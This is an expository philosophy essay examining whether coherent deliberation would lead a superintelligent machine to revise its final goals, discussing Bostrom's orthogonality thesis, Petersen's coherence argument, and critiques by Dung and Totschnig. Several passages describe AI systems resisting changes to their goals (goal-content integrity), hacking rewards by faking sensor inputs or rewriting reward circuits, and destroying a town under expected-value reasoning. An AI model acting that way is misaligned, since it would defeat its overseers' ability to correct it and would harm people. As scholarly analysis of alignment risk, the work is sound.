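Putting beliefs in the same network creates a similar risk. Joseph and colleagues accept that their agent may discard beliefs that contradict its decisions, and compare this to cognitive dissonance in people. If the robot wants to deliver a parcel across a bridge and believes the bridge is closed, it could make its attitudes fit together by giving up either the delivery or the belief. The designer has to give observations enough weight that the robot gives up the delivery.

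## The argument that coherent deliberation would change a machine's final goals

The delivery robot gives up one delivery when it learns that the bridge is closed, but it keeps its goal of delivering parcels. People can also ask whether a goal is worth having at all. If a machine much more intelligent than any human did the same, it might drop a harmful goal that its designers had given it by mistake.

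Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, warned against counting on deliberation to change a machine's final goals. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that almost any level of intelligence could go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be brilliant at all three and care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. This resembles instrumentalism, but Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if counting sand is an irrational goal, a machine could lack whatever faculty would reveal this and still plan very well.

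The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* explains that possible designs include both paperclip makers and nice machines, and that the thesis doesn't predict which of them anyone will want to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which would be a much stronger claim. Someone can accept that a brilliant machine could have the goal of counting grains of sand and still think that most brilliant machines would have decent goals.

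Bostrom also gives a reason to expect a machine to keep whatever goal it has. A machine that wants paperclips will probably make more of them if it still wants them next year, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals. He calls this *goal-content integrity* and lists exceptions. For example, a machine might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it. He adds that people's goals can be inconsistent, and that some people might want to change theirs for that reason.

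### From unclear goals to other people's goals

Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, plays devil's advocate against Bostrom. His argument has roughly six steps:

1. A final goal of any real complexity leaves too much open for programmers to write it out in full.
2. The machine therefore has to learn its final goal.
3. It learns by looking for coherence among its possible goals and its beliefs.
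4. A coherent plan has to fit the goals of the machine's future selves.
5. No sharp line separates those future selves from copies and descendants or, looking backwards, from the people who built the machine.
6. Reasoning coherently about everyone's goals is ethical reasoning.

The claim about complexity is persuasive even for Bostrom's best-known example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A programmer would have to decide whether staples or clips 20 nanometres long count, and whether a clip still counts when nobody is left to use it. If only usable clips count, the machine has a reason to keep some people alive.

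It's harder to see how a machine could *learn* a final goal. If it changes the goal for a reason, that reason must come from some further standard, which was its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma.

Petersen's answer relies on the view, which Richardson also defends, that people reason about ends by making vague ones more exact. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, we can say either that he learned a new final goal or that he always wanted to be happy and found out what happiness involves. Petersen sees no sharp line between the two descriptions. The machine can likewise make its vague goal more exact, using overall coherence as the standard. In 2016 he held that this standard is substantive enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal.

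Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, instead calls maximal coherence the agent's true final goal. This accepts Hume's dilemma, since one goal now stays fixed while the others change. It also gives the machine an easy way to cheat, which Petersen calls "thinkful wishing". This is the reverse of wishful thinking, as when someone decides that the grapes they can't reach weren't worth having. Petersen concedes that an agent couldn't seek coherence alone because it needs some goals already in place, so the proposal again depends on priorities.

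To show that coherence extends over time, Petersen uses Hortense, Street's name for someone whose indifference to future Tuesdays brings her into conflict with her later self. Hortense has to hire thugs to drag her to the operation she booked for Tuesday. Petersen thinks Hortense effectively changes her final goals twice a week, so even Bostrom should call her instrumentally irrational.

Software can be copied and redesigned, so a machine planning next year's work may not know whether it, a copy or a redesigned descendant will do the job, and it is unclear which of these is its future self. Bostrom suggested that we might then tell agents apart by their final values, as *teleological threads*, instead of by their bodies or memories. Petersen extends these threads back to the machine's designers. The machine aims its successors at its goals, just as its designers aimed it at theirs, so what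 they wanted is relevant to what it should want. The designers of a paperclip-making machine presumably wanted clips that hold paper together. Even a mad designer who wanted to turn her former boss into paperclips belongs to threads that began with other people. The machine therefore ends up considering everybody's goals, and treats conflicts among them as it treats conflicts among its own.

### Blending a final goal from simpler ones

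Petersen uses Thagard and Millgram's work to describe coherence, but he does not build a network or calculate a score in either of his papers. He adopts Thagard and Verbeurgt's claim that seeking coherence means satisfying weighted constraints, and illustrates it with a wedding planner who rates how well each pair of guests gets on and looks for the seating plan with the highest total. In his 2003 doctoral thesis he extended DECO to beliefs and desires, but he now leans towards minimum description length, another measure that Millgram mentions. It favours the theory that allows the shortest combined description of itself and the data.

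In the later paper, Petersen proposes training a machine on many simple goals that blend into one complex goal. Petersen calls such a machine *miktotelic*, from the Greek for "mixed" and "end". A machine rewarded only for seeing piles of paperclips could tape a photograph of one over its camera. If it is also rewarded for the feel of wire and the sound of clips landing on a pile, the photograph is no longer enough. Petersen thinks evolution did something similar with people, who get separate rewards for eating, having sex and caring for children, and on average end up reproducing.

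The same method might give a machine a goal as vague as human happiness. A machine rewarded only for smiles might fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. Petersen would add rewards for laughter, contented sighs, people's reports of happiness, certain brain scans and the absence of coercion. A formula would combine these into one number, perhaps with a steep penalty if any stayed too low for too long. While working out how to balance them, the machine might guess that a single thing underlies most of them and start investigating it.

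However, the machine's own reward circuit also lies behind all of these signals. A machine that could rewrite itself might set their total to its maximum and ignore people altogether. Petersen admits in the earlier paper that several signals are less likely to help in this case.

Petersen's human example is the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who later told an interviewer that he did apply his own theory. He and his wife scored and weighted ten objectives, then acted for a week as if they had decided, to see how they slept. Petersen makes up scores for three objectives to show the problem they faced.

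| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Equal weights | Weights 5, 3, 2 | Weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

The scores don't determine the weights. Petersen thinks people agonise over such choices because some blends really would be better for them, and that this makes it true that they have a further goal, such as happiness, which they only partly understand. But people also agonise over close calls where either choice would have been fine.

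### One goal and many goals

If a machine's final goal is the only element with priority, the division that maximizes Thagard and Verbeurgt's coherence score *W* always accepts that goal. Suppose the goal is to make clips of an exact alloy, shape and size. Swapping everything accepted with everything rejected leaves the same constraints satisfied, so any division that rejects the goal scores lower than its opposite, which also gains the goal's priority. This holds however many other elements there are and however badly they conflict. Coherence can still help the machine decide how to pursue the goal, such as where to mine its ore.

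The same reasoning applies to a machine with several final goals. The goals it accepts must have at least half of the total priority, because otherwise the swap would raise the score. If paperclips have a priority of 10, and honesty, safety and grateful customers have 3 each, the machine keeps the paperclips whatever it learns about how the goals conflict. If paperclips have a priority of 8, the other three together outweigh them, and the machine might give them up.

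Beliefs based on observation also have priority, and could count against even a single goal. Petersen's example is a machine that wants to make clips from a substance called phlebotinum and learns that phlebotinum doesn't exist. The machine should drop the goal because it is impossible, not because it is bad.

Petersen accepts that his argument doesn't cover simple goals that a machine doesn't need to learn. He is inclined to doubt that a superintelligence could have such a goal, because the huge range of means available to it might make the goal itself complex. If one could have a simple goal, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble".

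Coherence has more influence when a machine has many goals. Suppose its designers reward it for the sight of clips, the sound of clips, thanks from customers and repeat orders, each with a priority of 4. It is choosing between two versions of its final goal, "make clips people can use" and "make anything clip-shaped". The second is quicker to carry out, so it serves sight and sound with a weight of 4 each, while the first serves them with a weight of 2 each. The first also serves thanks and orders with a weight of 4 each. The second conflicts with thanks and orders, with a weight of 6 each, because turning everything into clips leaves no customers. The two versions also conflict with each other, with a weight of 6.

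| Signals the designers included | Best score with usable clips only | Best score with anything clip-shaped only |
|---|---|---|
| Sight, sound, thanks, repeat orders | 46 | 42 |
| Sight, sound, thanks | 32 | 32 |
| Sight, sound | 18 | 22 |

With all four signals, the machine settles on the sensible version, though nobody made that version a priority. If the designers leave out repeat orders, the two versions tie. If they also leave out thanks, the machine prefers the version that destroys its customers, even though it reasons equally well in all three cases.

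Petersen calls this the recipe problem. Engineers usually find a good recipe by trial and error, but he expects the first error with a superintelligence to be the last. In the earlier paper he accepted that a coherent Caligula seems possible, so his argument there also relies on what the machine believes about itself and other agents. The later paper relies more on choosing the right simple initial goals. He suggests starting from people's varied judgments of right and wrong and letting the machine look for principles that unify them, as philosophers do. Its conclusions might improve on ours, but if we disagreed with them, we would need a way to tell whether it understood more than we did or had started from a bad recipe.

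### Learning a goal and deliberating about it

Petersen's argument requires that the machine can reason carefully while its final goal is still open. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, gives reasons to doubt that this will happen. Developers train most advanced systems at least partly on rewards, and some systems trained this way on video games have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing properly. They became very skilled without acquiring a more sensible goal. Dung thinks the reward seems to fix such a system's final goal independently of its reasoning, though he leaves open whether this would hold for a system that could handle many kinds of real-world tasks.

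Deliberation comes too late to change a machine's final goal if training fixes that goal first. Dung accepts that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goal, but says it might have no motive to change it, since a machine that wants paperclips would end up with fewer of them if it stopped wanting them. He cites Petersen's later paper in support. He answers the objection that people do revise their final goals by suggesting that these goals might really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reasoning.

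Petersen's best reply is that a machine may have to keep working out what its goal means long after training. Wolfhart Totschnig (2020) takes up Petersen's paperclip example to make this point in *Fully Autonomous AI*. An agent defines its goal in terms of its understanding of the world, so as that understanding develops, its interpretation of the goal will probably change too. This seems right for vague goals, and it's a good objection to the idea that goals and beliefs are entirely separate. But a changed goal need not be a better one, and Totschnig asks how confident we can be that a machine choosing its own principles would respect human beings. According to a commentary also titled *Fully Autonomous AI*, he thinks a system's values would control how it changed its goals. If so, we face Hume's dilemma again, because we can ask where those values came from.

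Uncertainty about the goal may not make the machine cautious in the meantime. Petersen discusses a design in which the machine assigns a probability to each possible goal and chooses the action with the highest weighted average value. Suppose it assigns 80 per cent to the goal of making usable clips and 20 per cent to the goal of making anything clip-shaped. An ordinary factory would make 100 usable clips, worth 100 under either goal. Melting down the town would make 1,000 useless ones, worth nothing under the first goal and 1,000 under the second, for an average of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. The machine would therefore melt down the town, despite an 80 per cent probability that the resulting clips are worthless. Its designers could prevent this by counting the town's destruction as a large loss, but the concern for the town would then come from them.

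Reasoning might also change a goal through moral knowledge. Dung attributes to Olle Häggström the argument that if there are moral truths, a superintelligence would know them, and if sincere moral judgments always motivate, it would act on them. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström calls his criticisms of Bostrom's approach "far from conclusive". Dung replies that philosophers who think moral judgments always motivate usually allow that someone could write excellent ethics papers and not care, and deny only that this person's moral judgments are sincere. On their view, a machine could still call killing wrong while turning people into paperclips, but its judgment would be insincere.

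### Whether blurred boundaries produce concern for others

Petersen's most original step is to extend the argument from copies to other people. Henry Sidgwick gave the classic objection to such moves, that the distinction between one individual and another is real and fundamental. If I give something up for my future self, I get the benefit later, but if I give it up for a stranger, I don't. Petersen answers that once software can be a person, copying it shows there is no sharp line between persons in general.

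That may be true of copies, but a copy of the paperclip machine also wants paperclips, so the machine can treat a thousand copies of itself as equals without caring about anyone who wants something else. Bostrom sorts agents into threads by their final values, so if the machine's values already differ from its designers', they belong to different threads. The Hortense example doesn't support the argument either, because a machine that always wants paperclips doesn't conflict with its future selves.

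Petersen replies that while the machine is still learning its goal, it is not settled which thread it belongs to, and there are "just a lot of goals". But knowing what one's makers wanted isn't the same as wanting it. A woman who learns that her parents had her so that someone would take over the farm can still become a dentist. Petersen makes a similar point about evolution in the later paper, where he denies that people's one true final goal must be reproduction because nature shaped them to achieve it. The machine could regard its designers in the same way.

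He could answer that the woman has other goals to guide her, whereas a machine with a half-finished goal has no better guide than what its designers meant. This is convincing if the machine is already trying to find out what they meant. But in that case its designers gave it that aim, and the argument no longer shows that reasoning alone would lead the machine to adopt it.

Suppose the machine does consider everyone's goals. Petersen thinks that looking for coherence among them plausibly just is ethical reasoning, and suggests that the traditions of both Mill and Kant might be seen as recommending it. Consider two patients who will die unless one gets a healthy woman's heart and the other gets her liver. All three want to live, each with a priority of 4, and each patient's survival conflicts with the woman's with a weight of 6. Saving the patients scores 8 + 12 = 20 and sparing the woman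 scores 4 + 12 = 16, so the most coherent plan is to kill her. The machine could also count most people's goal of having hospitals where nobody does this, and with enough such goals the woman would live. A follower of Kant would say that her life shouldn't depend on how many other people have that goal.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, and notes that his claims are much less plausible together than separately. If the six steps were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 82 per cent to give that result. At 70 per cent each, the chance would fall to 12 per cent. In a footnote to the later paper, he calls the argument the best comfort he could come up with in response to Bostrom, but describes that comfort as "pretty cold".
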